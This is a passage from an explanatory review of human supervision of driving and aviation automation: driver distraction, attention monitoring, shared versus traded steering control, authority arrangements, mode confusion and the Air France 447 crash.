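The longest road studies in the meta-analysis better reflect ordinary use. Noble and colleagues followed 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation on, the drivers spent more time looking away from the road and were more likely to browse on their phones, although they were no more likely to do visual side tasks in general. Reagan and colleagues followed ten drivers for four weeks and found that they handled their phones more under automation only in the later part of the study. Such habits may take time to form, in which case a one-afternoon experiment would miss them.

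By contrast, Cooper and colleagues studied 30 drivers over six to eight weeks and found that they did fewer side tasks during the part of the study when they could choose whether to switch the automation on than when the researchers told them which mode to use. Experiments that require people to use automation may therefore exaggerate how distracted drivers become, at least among people who know they are in a study.

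Looking away is dangerous if the car makes a mistake at that moment. In Mountain View, California, in March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot, which drivers are meant to supervise, left its lane where an exit ramp split off from the motorway. It hit a barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigated the crash, found that he had neither braked nor steered away. It concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him and that he relied too much on Autopilot. It also blamed the limits of the steering system and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers' attention.

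This crash fits nearly every step of Bainbridge's argument, except that the driver had not obviously lost any skill. He never took over, and takeover times can't describe such a case because a study can time only the people who respond.

A single investigation can show how supervision fails but not how often. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, which analyses insurance claims, compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW models with and without partial automation. They found little evidence that it prevented crashes, but this doesn't show that the systems cause more crashes than they prevent. Claims records usually identify what equipment a car has, not whether the driver had switched it on, so any effect of the automation is diluted by the miles driven without it.

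### Prompts, cameras and training

Carmakers mostly respond to inattention by detecting it and warning the driver. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) compared seven makers' supervised systems from about 2017. Most of the systems estimated attention from the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane. Only Cadillac's used a driver-facing camera, and Infiniti's appeared not to react to inattention at all.

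Tesla had the longest series of warnings. The car first displayed a message to hold the wheel, and two seconds later the edge of the display began to pulse. The first beeps came 15 seconds after the message. At 30 seconds the car warned that it was withdrawing automatic steering for the rest of the drive and began to slow down, and at 37 seconds it turned on the hazard lights. A driver looking at a phone could easily miss both visual warnings, and at a steady 30 metres per second the car would travel 450 metres between the message and the first beep.

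A hand on the wheel is also a poor measure of attention. Bainbridge pointed out that operators can write down numbers without noticing them, and a driver can similarly nudge the wheel every so often while reading. A camera is a stricter check because it tracks where the driver's eyes are pointing. But it can't detect whether a driver who is facing the road has understood that the car is about to miss a bend.

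Evidence that such measures work is still modest. Vasta and Biondi cite experiments in which sounds and vibrations reduced the distraction caused by looking away. They recommend sounds over visual alerts because visual alerts draw the eyes to the display. The title of a study that recorded drivers' brain activity, *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, is appropriately cautious. Fewer glances at a phone or a stronger brain response would be encouraging, but neither would show how many crashes a warning prevents.

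Other remedies change the driver's job. Cabrall and colleagues sort them into six groups:

- avoiding the supervisory role altogether
- using automation for less of the time
- changing how the role feels to the driver, for example by making control seem shared
- training, selecting or rewarding drivers
- supporting the driver's understanding of the system
- making better use of information from the surroundings

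Around 70% or more of the studies in the survey recommended something from each of the last two groups, and fewer than about 5% recommended avoiding the role. These figures don't measure whether the recommendations worked. Researchers may also be reluctant to tell an industry to give up a product it already sells.

Continuous steering support is one way to make control feel shared. Bainbridge suggested the simpler approach of letting plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Similarly, a car could switch its steering support off now and then, on a stretch of road where little can go wrong. This would give the driver practice and perhaps relieve boredom, but it would also take away part of what the buyer paid for and create an extra handover each time.

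She also explained that designers can't keep supervisors alert by making the machine fail more often, as researchers do in the laboratory, because the supervisors would stop trusting it.

### Whether it could still save lives

Supervised automation could still prevent more crashes than it causes. Before turning to the problems, Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) suggest in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* that a car that reliably stays in its lane and keeps its distance may help when driving is most demanding, for example in poor visibility or congested traffic. They also cite an estimate that such systems will significantly reduce crashes and deaths, though this is a prediction rather than a count of actual crashes.

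Bainbridge's argument doesn't settle the matter, because improving the machine can reduce uncorrected errors even if the driver becomes worse at catching them. The rate of uncorrected errors is the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the driver misses. If a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 12% of them, as in the best case in the simulator, one error goes uncorrected about every 8,300 miles. If an improved car errs only once every 10,000 miles, but its driver has become so complacent that they miss half of its errors, one goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles.

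Better automation leads to more uncaught errors only if the share of errors that drivers miss grows faster than the machine's errors shrink. If drivers miss 12% at first, that share can grow only about eightfold before it reaches 100%, which is too little to outweigh a tenfold improvement in the machine. If they miss only 2% at first, it can grow fiftyfold, which is more than enough. The outcome therefore depends on a share that nobody has measured reliably on real roads. The calculation leaves out the mistakes people make when they drive by hand, which automation might prevent.

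Crash counts would avoid the need to estimate these quantities separately, but only if the comparison is fair. Drivers mostly use supervised automation on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Suppose people crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million on other roads, and that the automation makes no difference. If they drive half of their manual miles on each kind of road, their overall manual rate is two crashes per million miles. If they use the automation only on motorways, their rate with it on is one per million, so the automation appears to halve the crash rate when the difference is due entirely to the roads.

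For a fair comparison, researchers therefore need to know when the system was on, for how many miles, on what kind of road and in what weather. They should compare these miles with manual miles driven by similar drivers in similar cars, ideally by the same drivers. They also have to count a crash against the automation if the driver switched it off, or the car handed back control, a few seconds before impact. Otherwise some of the worst takeovers would count as manual driving.

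If manual drivers crash once per million miles, researchers would need about 350 million miles in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in crashes. Fatal crashes are far rarer, at about 1.1 per 50 million miles for human drivers in the Insurance Institute's robotaxi comparison, so the same test for them would take roughly 16 billion miles in each mode. Carmakers are in the best position to supply the mileage, since many of their cars already record when the automation is on.

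## Shared control, in which person and machine act at once

One way to keep people attentive is shared control, in which the person and the machine do the task at the same time. Abbink and colleagues restrict the term to tasks that either could do alone in ideal circumstances. This excludes lane-departure warnings, and it also excludes the computer that stabilises a high-performance jet if no pilot could fly the jet without it. The two main methods of shared control are haptic shared control, in which the person and the machine both push on the same wheel, stick or handle, and input blending, in which a computer combines their commands.

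### Two springs on one wheel

Suppose a driver's arms and a car's steering motor each act like a spring that pulls the steering wheel towards a preferred angle. The pull grows with the distance from that angle, and a stiffer spring pulls harder over the same distance. The wheel comes to rest where the two pulls cancel out:

K_h · (θ_h − θ) + K_a · (θ_a − θ) = 0

Solving for θ gives

θ = (K_h·θ_h + K_a·θ_a) / (K_h + K_a)

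- θ is the angle at which the wheel settles.
- θ_h is the angle the driver is aiming for, and θ_a is the automation's target.
- K_h is the stiffness of the driver's arms, and K_a is the stiffness of the motor's pull.

If the driver wants the wheel at 0°, the automation's target is 4° and the driver is three times as stiff as the motor, the wheel settles at (3 × 0 + 1 × 4) / 4, or 1°. The driver is still pushing, because the wheel is 1° away from where they want it. They feel a steady pressure, so they know without looking at a display that the car is steering further to one side than they would like.

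If the driver tenses their arms until they are seven times as stiff as the motor, the wheel moves back to 0.5°. If the driver relaxes until arms and motor are equally stiff, it moves to 2°, and if the driver lets go, the automation holds it at 4°. The driver can therefore shift control gradually, without pressing a button.

The formula doesn't include forces from the road, which tend to turn the wheel back towards the centre in a bend. It also leaves out friction, the weight of the wheel and the driver's reaction time, so it can't show how quickly the wheel settles or whether it swings back and forth first.

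Setting K_a to zero gives manual steering, and a very high K_a amounts to automatic steering. If the motor is too stiff, the driver can hardly override it when it is wrong, and if it is too soft, it hardly helps. Early designers mostly found a value in between by trial and error.

An accelerator pedal can work in a similar way, with a motor that pushes back harder as the car gets closer to the vehicle ahead. But because the pedal can only resist the driver's foot, a motor too strong to override would only stop the car from accelerating, while a steering motor that strong would steer the car by itself.

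Surgeons use such forces as boundaries. Abbink and colleagues compare two robots that shape bone for joint implants. With ROBODOC, the surgeon plans the cut and then supervises while the robot mills the bone. With the RIO arm, the surgeon moves the cutting tool by hand and feels resistance only when the tool starts to leave the planned area.

### Blending two commands

With input blending, the person doesn't have to feel any force from the machine. A computer receives both commands and sends a mixture to the vehicle or robot:

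u = (1 − α)·u_h + α·u_a

- u is the command that the vehicle or robot carries out.
- u_h is the person's command, and u_a is the machine's.
- α is the machine's share, from 0 (manual control) to 1 (automatic control).

The steering-wheel formula is the same kind of average, with α equal to K_a / (K_h + K_a), or 0.25 in the example. But the driver can reduce α by gripping the wheel harder. With blending, the designer may fix α in advance, the person may set it, or the computer may adjust it during the task. Some researchers use "shared autonomy" for systems in which the computer adjusts α, but Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues treat the term as interchangeable with "shared control" in their 2026 survey, *Shared Control/Autonomy*, because most of the literature does.

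Abbink and colleagues object that blending leaves the final steering command to the machine, and that it hides what the machine is doing unless the designer adds feedback. They think it may work well where the automation is always reliable. One promising use is heart surgery with a remote-controlled robot, which moves its instruments in time with the heartbeat while the surgeon works on a steady image, as if the heart were still. The surgeon has little reason to override that movement. Blending is also the only option for someone who can't push on a control, such as a paralysed person who steers a wheelchair with brain signals.

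Averaging two safe steering commands can cause a collision. Suppose a box is directly in front of a wheelchair, and the user steers 10° left to get past it while the computer steers 10° right. Either command alone would miss the box, but with α at 0.5 the wheelchair goes straight ahead and hits it. If the chair has to turn at least 5° to clear the box, every value of α between 0.25 and 0.75 causes a collision.

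A shared steering wheel can also settle between the driver's input and the machine's, for the same reason. The driver feels the opposing force immediately and can push through it, whereas the wheelchair user discovers the conflict only when the chair fails to turn.

### Guessing what the person wants

The collision happens because the computer helps before inferring which way the user wants to go. If it first infers that the user is heading left, it can plan its own route on the left. Averaging 10° left with 8° left then gives a harmless 9° left. Hagenow and colleagues trace the popular version of this method to Dragan and Srinivasa, whose robot inferred the most plausible target from the person's movements so far and then helped the person reach it.

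Suppose someone is guiding a robot arm towards a table with a cup and a bowl on it, and the computer has to infer which one they want. It starts by treating the two as equally likely. The person then moves the arm in a direction that people choose four times as often when they want the cup. The odds are now four to one, so the probability of the cup is 80%. A second movement that favours the cup just as strongly makes the odds sixteen to one, or about 94%. If the computer raises α along with the probability, it helps little while the goal is unclear and more once the goal is fairly certain.

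Now suppose the person wanted the bowl all along and was only steering round a bottle. If α has reached 0.94 and the person pushes back as hard as they can, the arm keeps moving towards the cup at 88% of full speed. If the designer has capped α at 0.4, the same push moves the arm away from the cup at 20% of full speed. The cap lets the person override a wrong guess, but it also reduces the help they get when the guess is right.

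Pushing back is also evidence of what the person wants. If each push towards the bowl is four times as likely from someone who wants the bowl as from someone who wants the cup, two pushes bring the odds back to even and a third makes the bowl the favourite. The mistake is then brief, provided the computer bases its estimate on the person's commands. If it uses the arm's movement instead, it will count its own help towards the cup as further evidence that the person wants the cup.

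It is a worse problem if the person's goal isn't on the computer's list. If the person is reaching for a spoon but the list contains only the cup and the bowl, those two probabilities still add up to 100%, so the computer may assign a high probability to an object the person doesn't want. Hagenow and colleagues note that early systems often assumed a fixed set of goals, and they call for robots that detect gaps in their knowledge and defer to the person.

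Researchers have tried to improve the robot's guess about what the user intends by tracking where the user looks. They have also tried to reveal that guess before the robot acts, through forces on the controls or images in an augmented-reality headset. For a wheelchair steered by brain signals, Abbink and colleagues recommend that the chair announce a turn early enough for the user to overrule it.

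### How researchers build and test shared control

Hagenow and colleagues searched three leading robotics publications for work on shared control or shared autonomy from 2020 to 2024, and kept 195 of the 405 papers they found. They sorted these by the main benefit to the person:

| Main benefit | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better input | 111 | Forces guide a surgeon's needle while stitching |
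| Less input | 43 | A person positions a gripper, and the computer works out how to turn it |
| Less time | 31 | A robot polishes a part, and a person helps on the difficult stretches |
| More output | 10 | One person helps several robots, timed so that they need help at different moments |

Some of these systems fall outside Abbink and colleagues' definition of shared control. The polishing robot, for example, trades control with the person. The survey includes 12 papers on traded control and 14 on supervisory control, so its totals describe the whole range between manual and automatic control rather than shared control in the strict sense alone.

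Assistive robots were the most common application, with 49 papers, followed by general handling of objects (46) and medicine (35). The most common technique was optimisation, in 41 papers, followed by input blending (32) and the inference of goals or intentions (22). In optimisation, the computer searches for the action that best meets several aims at once, such as staying close to the person's command and avoiding obstacles. This prevents the wheelchair's collision, because 10° to the left is already safe, so the computer leaves it unchanged.

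Newer systems use generative models, which learn from recorded demonstrations to produce robot movements. Such a model can represent passing on the left and passing on the right as separate good options without averaging them, and the person's input can then determine which one the robot takes. One method treats the person's command as a noisy version of a good action and uses the model to remove the noise. But Hagenow and colleagues call autonomy based on these models brittle, and work combining them with shared control is still immature.

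Researchers have invented shared-control systems faster than they have tested them. Of the 195 papers, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually means that the researchers did no user study or only demonstrated the system themselves. Among those with more than two, the median was 10. Most experiments lasted less than an hour, and their tasks and measures differed so much that the results are hard to compare.

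The choice of tasks also favours the designers. Abbink and colleagues admitted in 2018 that they and others had mostly tested shared control on the tasks it was built for, an approach they called "rather self-confirming". A trial in which a robot arm helps ten people pick up the cup it was programmed to recognise shows that the method can work, but not how it would perform with a different object, such as a spoon.

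### When assistance moves its own limits

A computer that adjusts its own share of control must base the adjustment on quantities such as the operator's workload or trust, which its assistance also affects. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) describe how this can go wrong through what they call safety drift. Faulty assistance changes how the aircraft flies, which changes the limits the computer calculates from the flight, and the new limits let the faulty assistance continue.

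Suppose a system limits a pilot's workload to 20% above its level a minute earlier, and a fault raises the workload by 15% every minute. The workload doubles in five minutes without ever exceeding the limit, because the limit rises with it. If the limit were instead 20% above the workload the pilot would have had without assistance, the workload would exceed it in the second minute.

Uzun and Yildiz's remedy follows this second approach. Alongside the real flight, the computer runs a model of the same pilot flying the same task with no help. It sets the workload limits from this baseline, which the assistance can't affect. Workload here means

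w = y_h² + (dy_h/dt)²

where y_h is the pilot's command. It is high when the pilot makes large or rapid inputs.

A filter then looks for the assistance closest to what the automation proposed that still respects the limits. One limit keeps the pilot's workload within the range set by the baseline, and another stops the real flight from departing too far from it. If b is the distance left to a limit, the filter requires

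db/dt ≥ −γ·b

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The closer the flight gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach, and at the limit itself it may go no further. The filter can always find a solution, because the design guarantees that switching the assistance off satisfies every limit.

In simulations of an F-16 following a target pitch angle, the method stopped the limits from drifting under four kinds of severely unsafe assistance. The simulated pilot was a formula, so the result is more a check of the mathematics than a test of how people cope. A real pilot who is startled or tired will differ from the baseline, and the limits will then be wrong from the start. The limit on departures from the baseline also restricts good assistance, since a pilot who gets a lot of useful help flies differently from one who gets none.

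The idea is still promising because it uses target tracking, the well-understood part of manual control, to restrain a mixed system that is much harder to predict. Doing the same for city driving would be difficult.

The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of unsafe assistance because its flight-control software intervened repeatedly in response to faulty sensor data. But the software's authority was fixed, so the accidents show the danger of bad assistance rather than of drift in authority.

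### What a guiding wheel does for drivers

The best evidence from people comes from steering experiments. In an early one, Griffiths and Gillespie (2005) found that a steering wheel that guided the driver improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29%. The second effect also carries a risk, because drivers may use the spare time to look at a phone.

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes several later studies, which found benefits of varying size. In a simulator study by Melman and colleagues, drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering by hand and 7.4 with a guiding wheel. On a wider road, Petermeijer and colleagues measured 23 centimetres by hand and 14 or 16 with guidance, depending on the type of guidance.

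Melman's drivers also drove faster with the guidance, averaging 113.3 km/h compared with 105.7 km/h without it. The guidance kept them 1.3 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane, but because a car's energy in a crash rises with the square of its speed, their cars had about 15% more energy. The researchers could prevent the increase in speed by gradually weakening the guidance above a set speed.

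For car following, the case is even weaker. One study found that the time gap to the car ahead varied slightly more with a haptic pedal (0.49 to 0.55 seconds) than without one (0.48 seconds). The 2022 article cites another study as showing an improvement, but it gives figures of 0.23 with the pedal and 0.20 without, which would mean the pedal made things worse unless the figures were swapped.

In a 2012 study by Mulder and colleagues, drivers whose steering wheel was guided by a motor strayed less from the lane than drivers steering by hand, and less than the motor did when nobody held the wheel. Abbink presents this as a case of person and machine together doing better than either alone. But the motor's forces were deliberately weak, which put it at a disadvantage when steering alone. A motor designed to steer alone would be stronger, and de Winter and colleagues include older test data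 in which an automatic controller kept to its lane more accurately than a human driver.

### When driver and car push in opposite directions

Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020) studied conflicting forces in a simulated emergency. The automation steered round a pedestrian in the way, did nothing, or steered into oncoming traffic. Guidance on the wheel was strong for some drivers and weak for others. In another condition, the automation disconnected the wheel and steered alone.

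De Winter used the results to estimate what would happen in 1,000 such emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into traffic in 1%. He expected 10 collisions with automation alone, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance. At most 10 of the 228 could have happened when the automation was wrong, so in his estimate drivers with weak guidance crashed in at least 22% of the emergencies in which the wheel was pushing them the right way.

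He adds that automation alone would still do better if it were right only 75% of the time, in which case it would cause 250 collisions. Strong guidance would cause more than that only if drivers crashed in about 86% or more of the cases in which it pushed them into traffic, which would mean they rarely overrode it. The spring formula predicts this dilemma, because a motor stiff enough to correct a panicking driver can also overpower a sensible one.

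The estimate strongly supports letting a machine steer alone in a real emergency, but it leaves out false alarms. A car spends nearly all its time in ordinary traffic, and if it sometimes swerves to avoid a pedestrian who isn't there, a driver who can hold the wheel straight is valuable.

Conflicts also affect how drivers feel about the car. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset overtake slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming cars. The drivers controlled only the steering, and the speed stayed at 50 km/h. At some point in each assisted drive, the car would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened, and it gave no warning.

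Each driver did four drives with shared control and four with traded control. Under traded control, the automation gave up the steering whenever the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres to the wheel, about the torque produced by hanging a 100-gram weight on the rim of a wheel 40 centimetres across. It began to take the steering back once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

The more the driver's and the automation's steering forces conflicted, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions. Drivers commented that resistance to their steering and a mismatch of intentions reduced their sense of control, while subtle guidance in the direction they wanted to go increased it. A car might therefore be able to detect from the forces on the wheel that its driver feels misunderstood, without asking. But the result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that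 the conflict caused the feeling. The participants were young people from one university, and George and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary evidence for the method rather than general facts about drivers. The drivers also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed in every assisted drive, whereas a car owner would face failures rarely and unexpectedly.

Petermeijer and colleagues (2022) compared traded and shared control in a real car on a test track, using the same automation for both. The car's planned path ran uncomfortably close to a parked car. Under traded control, drivers switched the automation off by taking over. Under shared control, it stayed on while they steered further out against the resistance of the wheel. Drivers preferred shared control, although de Winter and colleagues expect both to annoy people.

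### When the support disappears

The clearest result in favour of sharing comes from an experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in 2008. A simulated sensor failure silently switched the automation off just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while all those who had been leaving it to the automation went off the road.

The spring formula suggests why. When K_a drops to zero, the wheel moves to the angle the driver is already aiming for. In the first example it would turn from 1° to 0°, which the driver might barely notice. A driver whose hands are in their lap isn't aiming for any angle and first has to notice that the car needs steering.

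De Winter objects that such a failure is very unlikely, because the whole system would have to stop without warning at the worst possible moment. This fairly questions how often sharing would help in this way, but it doesn't weaken the result. A better reason for caution is that these drivers had used the guidance only briefly. Research on learning movements has found that physically guiding people doesn't help them learn and may hinder them, so someone who has relied on a guiding wheel for years may cope less well without it. No long-term study has tested this.

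### Sharing or trading

The three authors held their debate in front of students for about ten years before they published it. Abbink argues for haptic shared control and de Winter for traded control, although de Winter had co-written the 2018 paper that set out design principles for shared control. Petermeijer then looks for common ground. The positions are deliberately sharp, and Petermeijer accuses both colleagues of picking results that suit them.

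De Winter starts with six pitfalls of automation, which Abbink accepts. Abbink blames them on traded control, while de Winter thinks sharing has many of the same faults:

| Pitfall | Abbink's case for sharing | De Winter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the road, or of what the automation is set to do | The driver feels through the wheel what the car is doing | The forces may be too weak to feel, so the driver can't tell whether the system is on |
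| Losing skill | The driver keeps steering | Physical guidance may hinder learning |
| Having too little to do, then suddenly too much | The work stays fairly even | Current systems need warnings and status lights, which add work |
| Changing behaviour in ways that cancel the benefit | Designers can anticipate this | Drivers sped up, and a speed limiter would be a simpler cure |
| Relying on the automation too much | Constant involvement discourages it | Serious crashes are rare and have other causes too |
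| Not using the automation when it would help | A correction doesn't switch it off | Opposing forces are annoying |

Some of these arguments have better support than others. As evidence that drivers can rely too little on automation, de Winter cites a 2017 study in which they trusted lane-keeping assistance, which pushes on the wheel, less than adaptive cruise control, which takes over the speed. Abbink's claim that steering keeps drivers mentally involved is plausible, but Petermeijer points out that it has little evidence behind it and that drivers could hold the wheel while thinking about something else.

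Losing skill may matter less than either side suggests. In a 1958 experiment by Ammons and colleagues, people who returned to a tracking task after one or two years performed worse at first but recovered within about 15 minutes. That is quick for retraining, but a driver who has to take over on a motorway has far less time.

Abbink's main argument for shared control is that as long as drivers are legally responsible for crashes, they must be able to correct the car at any moment, and that someone already steering can do this sooner than someone watching. He accepts that trading control is better once the automation is reliable enough for the manufacturer to take responsibility. He also accepts that trading works in airliners, where trained pilots usually have more time to respond, but thinks drivers lack both the training and the time.

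De Winter replies that people cause most crashes, so it makes little sense to send a good steering command through a person who may spoil it. His best example is automatic emergency braking, which European regulators require and which works without the driver. Abbink excludes it because it acts only at the last moment, when no driver could respond in time, and nobody relies on it for ordinary driving. De Winter thinks Abbink is excluding an inconvenient counterexample. The exclusion follows from Abbink's published definition, under which either partner must be able to do the task alone, but it limits his argument to everyday steering and speed control and leaves emergencies to the machine.

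Events since 2022 only partly support de Winter's position. He cites Waymo's taxis, but they have no driver ready to take the wheel, so their good safety record is better evidence for full automation than for trading control with a driver. He also cites Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, which the company has since put on hold.

Direct comparisons of sharing and trading control are rare. Abbink and colleagues describe one on busy expressways around Minneapolis and St Paul, where drivers preferred a haptic pedal to both adaptive cruise control and manual driving, mainly because the cruise control switched off whenever traffic slowed and they were tired of switching it back on. Newer cruise control can follow the car ahead down to a standstill, so the same drivers might choose differently now.

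Petermeijer argues that each arrangement suits different surroundings. In simple surroundings, such as a motorway with clear markings, the automation rarely fails and can alert the driver early when it needs help, so trading control works best. In moderately complex settings, the automation's limits are harder to foresee, so shared control works better because a driver who is already steering can correct errors as they occur. In the most complex settings, such as a city centre with mixed traffic, he expects even shared control to hinder the driver more than it helps, so the driver has to steer alone.

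This is a sensible compromise, and it fits the finding that drivers make more mistakes when they get little warning before taking over. But de Winter and colleagues stress that the curves behind it are hypothetical. "Complexity" also depends partly on what the automation can do, so surroundings that require sharing now may be simple enough for trading after a software update. To test the idea, researchers would need to measure complexity separately from how well the automation performs. Otherwise, any success for sharing could be taken as proof that the surroundings were moderately complex.

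## Who has the final say, and how the person knows it

Authority is the power to decide which action goes ahead when person and machine disagree. When a driver and a guiding steering wheel push in opposite directions, the stronger push prevails, but most other systems settle such conflicts by a rule. In input blending, for instance, the machine's share α sets how authority is divided between person and machine.

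Authority differs from ability, which means having the skill, information and time to do the task, and from legal responsibility, which means having to answer for the result. A driver who falls asleep in a car with supervised steering is unable to drive but is still legally responsible, and still has authority because the car would obey any movement of the wheel. Automatic emergency braking has the ability and, for a second or two, the authority to stop the car, but it cannot be held legally responsible.

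A sensible rule for designers is to give nobody more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The law doesn't always follow this rule. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, as first written, required drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, which no driver can do if a child runs into the road half a second ahead of the car.

Either the person or the automation may be able to change how they share a task. A pilot can switch the autopilot off, but the autopilot can also switch itself off, and then the pilot has to fly whether ready or not.

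### Approval, veto, override and limits

Designers can divide authority in four main ways:

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Who prevails | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Nothing happens | The person | Time to judge each proposal |
| Veto within a time limit | The machine acts | The person, until time runs out | To notice and judge the proposal in time |
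| Override at any time | The machine carries on | The person | To notice an error and know how to stop it |
| Limits the person can't exceed | The limits have nothing to block | The machine, at the limit | To know where the limits are and when they apply |

Approval works well when a delay does little harm, as when a software agent asks before it changes a file. A veto lets the machine act without an answer, but the operator may not keep up if proposals arrive too fast. Suppose an operator needs three seconds to judge a proposal and has five seconds to veto it. If two proposals arrive together, the operator needs six seconds to judge both, and the machine may carry out the second before the operator has finished judging it. Under approval, the second proposal would wait until the operator had judged it.

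A person may be allowed to override automation at any time, but usually has to do so before the automation's error causes harm. For example, a driver who can overrule a car's steering has to do so early enough to keep the car from hitting a barrier.

### Keeping the decision to fire

In a simulator experiment, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) compared manual control, full automation, and an approval condition in which pilots kept the decision to release a weapon. Twelve pilots steered along a path, watched five lights and four gauges, and dealt with about one ground target a minute. They always did the steering and monitoring themselves. In the manual trials they also found and identified the targets, chose the weapons and fired them, while under full automation the computer did all of the target and weapon tasks.

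The pilots steered better when they kept only the decision to fire than they did under manual control, and better still under full automation. The averages printed in the paper contradict this, with a larger error for automated trials (1.37) than for manual ones (1.19), but the text and the graph's caption both describe manual steering as worse. The pilots responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds when they kept the decision and in 3.81 seconds under full automation, and neither time differed significantly from manual control. The differences between partial and full automation in steering and response time only just passed the usual 5% threshold for significance.

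Hancock's recommendation that pilots keep the final decision follows only if a half-second difference on the gauges matters more than accurate steering. He admits the two are hard to weigh against each other. The experiment also produced no data on how well pilots would have handled the targets under full automation, because the computer did that task.

The errors Hancock planted are a better reason to require the pilot's approval. For the last target in each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon. Pilots who watched the fully automatic system missed only one of these errors, but by the time they noticed the others, the computer had already fired. If the computer had needed their approval, they could have refused. The trials lasted only six minutes, though, and the pilots knew someone would question them about the targets afterwards, so they probably watched more closely than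 they would on a long patrol.

### When the machine should act without asking

Engineers often hold that the person must have final authority over the automation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that this depends on the situation, because people sometimes have no time to use their authority. They compare a car that warns its driver with one that brakes by itself when the vehicle ahead slows sharply and the driver hasn't reacted. The chances of preventing the accident are

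P(warning) = s · b · r

P(braking) = s · b

- s is the probability that the computer recognises the danger.
- b is the probability that it recognises that the driver isn't braking.
- r is the probability that the driver responds to the warning in time.

If s is 0.98, b is 0.99 and r is 0.8, the warning prevents 78% of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 97%. Since r can't be more than 1, a warning can never do better than automatic braking.

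The warning system and the automatic braking system react equally often to dangers that aren't there. A false warning annoys the driver, but false braking may cause a rear-end collision. The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information. Automatic braking can wait until almost the last moment, but a warning must come early enough for the driver to react.

The formulas assume that the brakes always work on command and that the computer's two checks fail independently. Both assumptions are reasonable here. For example, low sun may blind the camera that detects danger but doesn't affect the brake pedal sensor. The argument is therefore strong for emergencies that last a second or two, but weaker for a machine that may act against the person for minutes, because the person then has time to discover that the machine is wrong.

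Inagaki and Sheridan's other example is a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car behind. The computer can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer, or ignore the driver's steering for a while. They call stiffening the wheel soft protection, because the driver can still turn it, and ignoring the steering hard protection. Aircraft makers have long disagreed about whether to use soft or hard protection.

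### The same input with a different effect

A person can use authority well only if they know how the machine will respond. That depends on its mode, the setting that determines how it reacts to inputs and events. Mode confusion occurs when a person acts as if the machine were in a different mode.

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The pilots probably entered "33" for a 3.3-degree descent, while the autopilot was in a mode where that meant 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed, 3.3 degrees is only about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft descended roughly four times as steeply as the pilots would have intended. They had full authority over the autopilot, which followed the setting they had entered.

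Modes are harder to follow when the machine changes them itself. A pilot who presses a button to change modes has a reason to check the result, but may be busy with something else when the computer changes modes in response to a faulty sensor.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. It had been cruising at 35,000 feet with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested.

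The aircraft measured its speed through three pitot probes, tubes that face the oncoming air. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigators, the flight computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the rest. If those two also disagree, the computers reject both because they have no way to determine which is right. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that night, and the computers rejected the speeds.

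The computers then changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", two modes that determine how the aircraft responds to the pilots' side-sticks. In normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall and lose most of their lift. In alternate law, the aircraft only warns of a stall. The pilots therefore suddenly had more authority when they had the least information.

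The BEA's timeline shows who was flying and what the crew could see or hear:

| Time | Who commanded what | What the crew saw or heard |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2:10:05 | The autopilot steered and the autothrust set the power | Normal displays |
| 2:10:05 | Both disconnected, and the copilot on the right took the controls | The left speed display dropped from about 275 to 60 knots, guidance bars vanished, and the stall warning sounded twice briefly |
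| 2:10:16 | He pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds | The other copilot announced that they had lost the speeds, mentioned alternate law, and read out messages in a disorganised way |
| 2:10:36 | He had lowered the nose somewhat at his colleague's request, but the aircraft was still climbing | The left speed display became correct again after 29 seconds |
| 2:10:51 | He raised the nose again with the thrust levers at full power | The stall warning began to sound continuously |
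| 2:11:37 | The left copilot took priority for his own stick, and the right one took it back almost at once | Neither made the standard callout |
| About 2:11:42 | The right copilot was still flying when the captain returned | The speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| About 2:12:17 | The right copilot pushed the nose down | The speeds became valid again and the stall warning came back |
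| About 2:13:47 | Both copilots moved their sticks, and the right one told the other to take over | No voice or display had explained the whole failure |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ended | The ground warning had been sounding |

Some of the automation stayed active. As the copilot kept pulling, the computers moved the horizontal tail from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, which helped hold the aircraft in the stall. They were carrying out his command, and he didn't need to touch the trim wheel.

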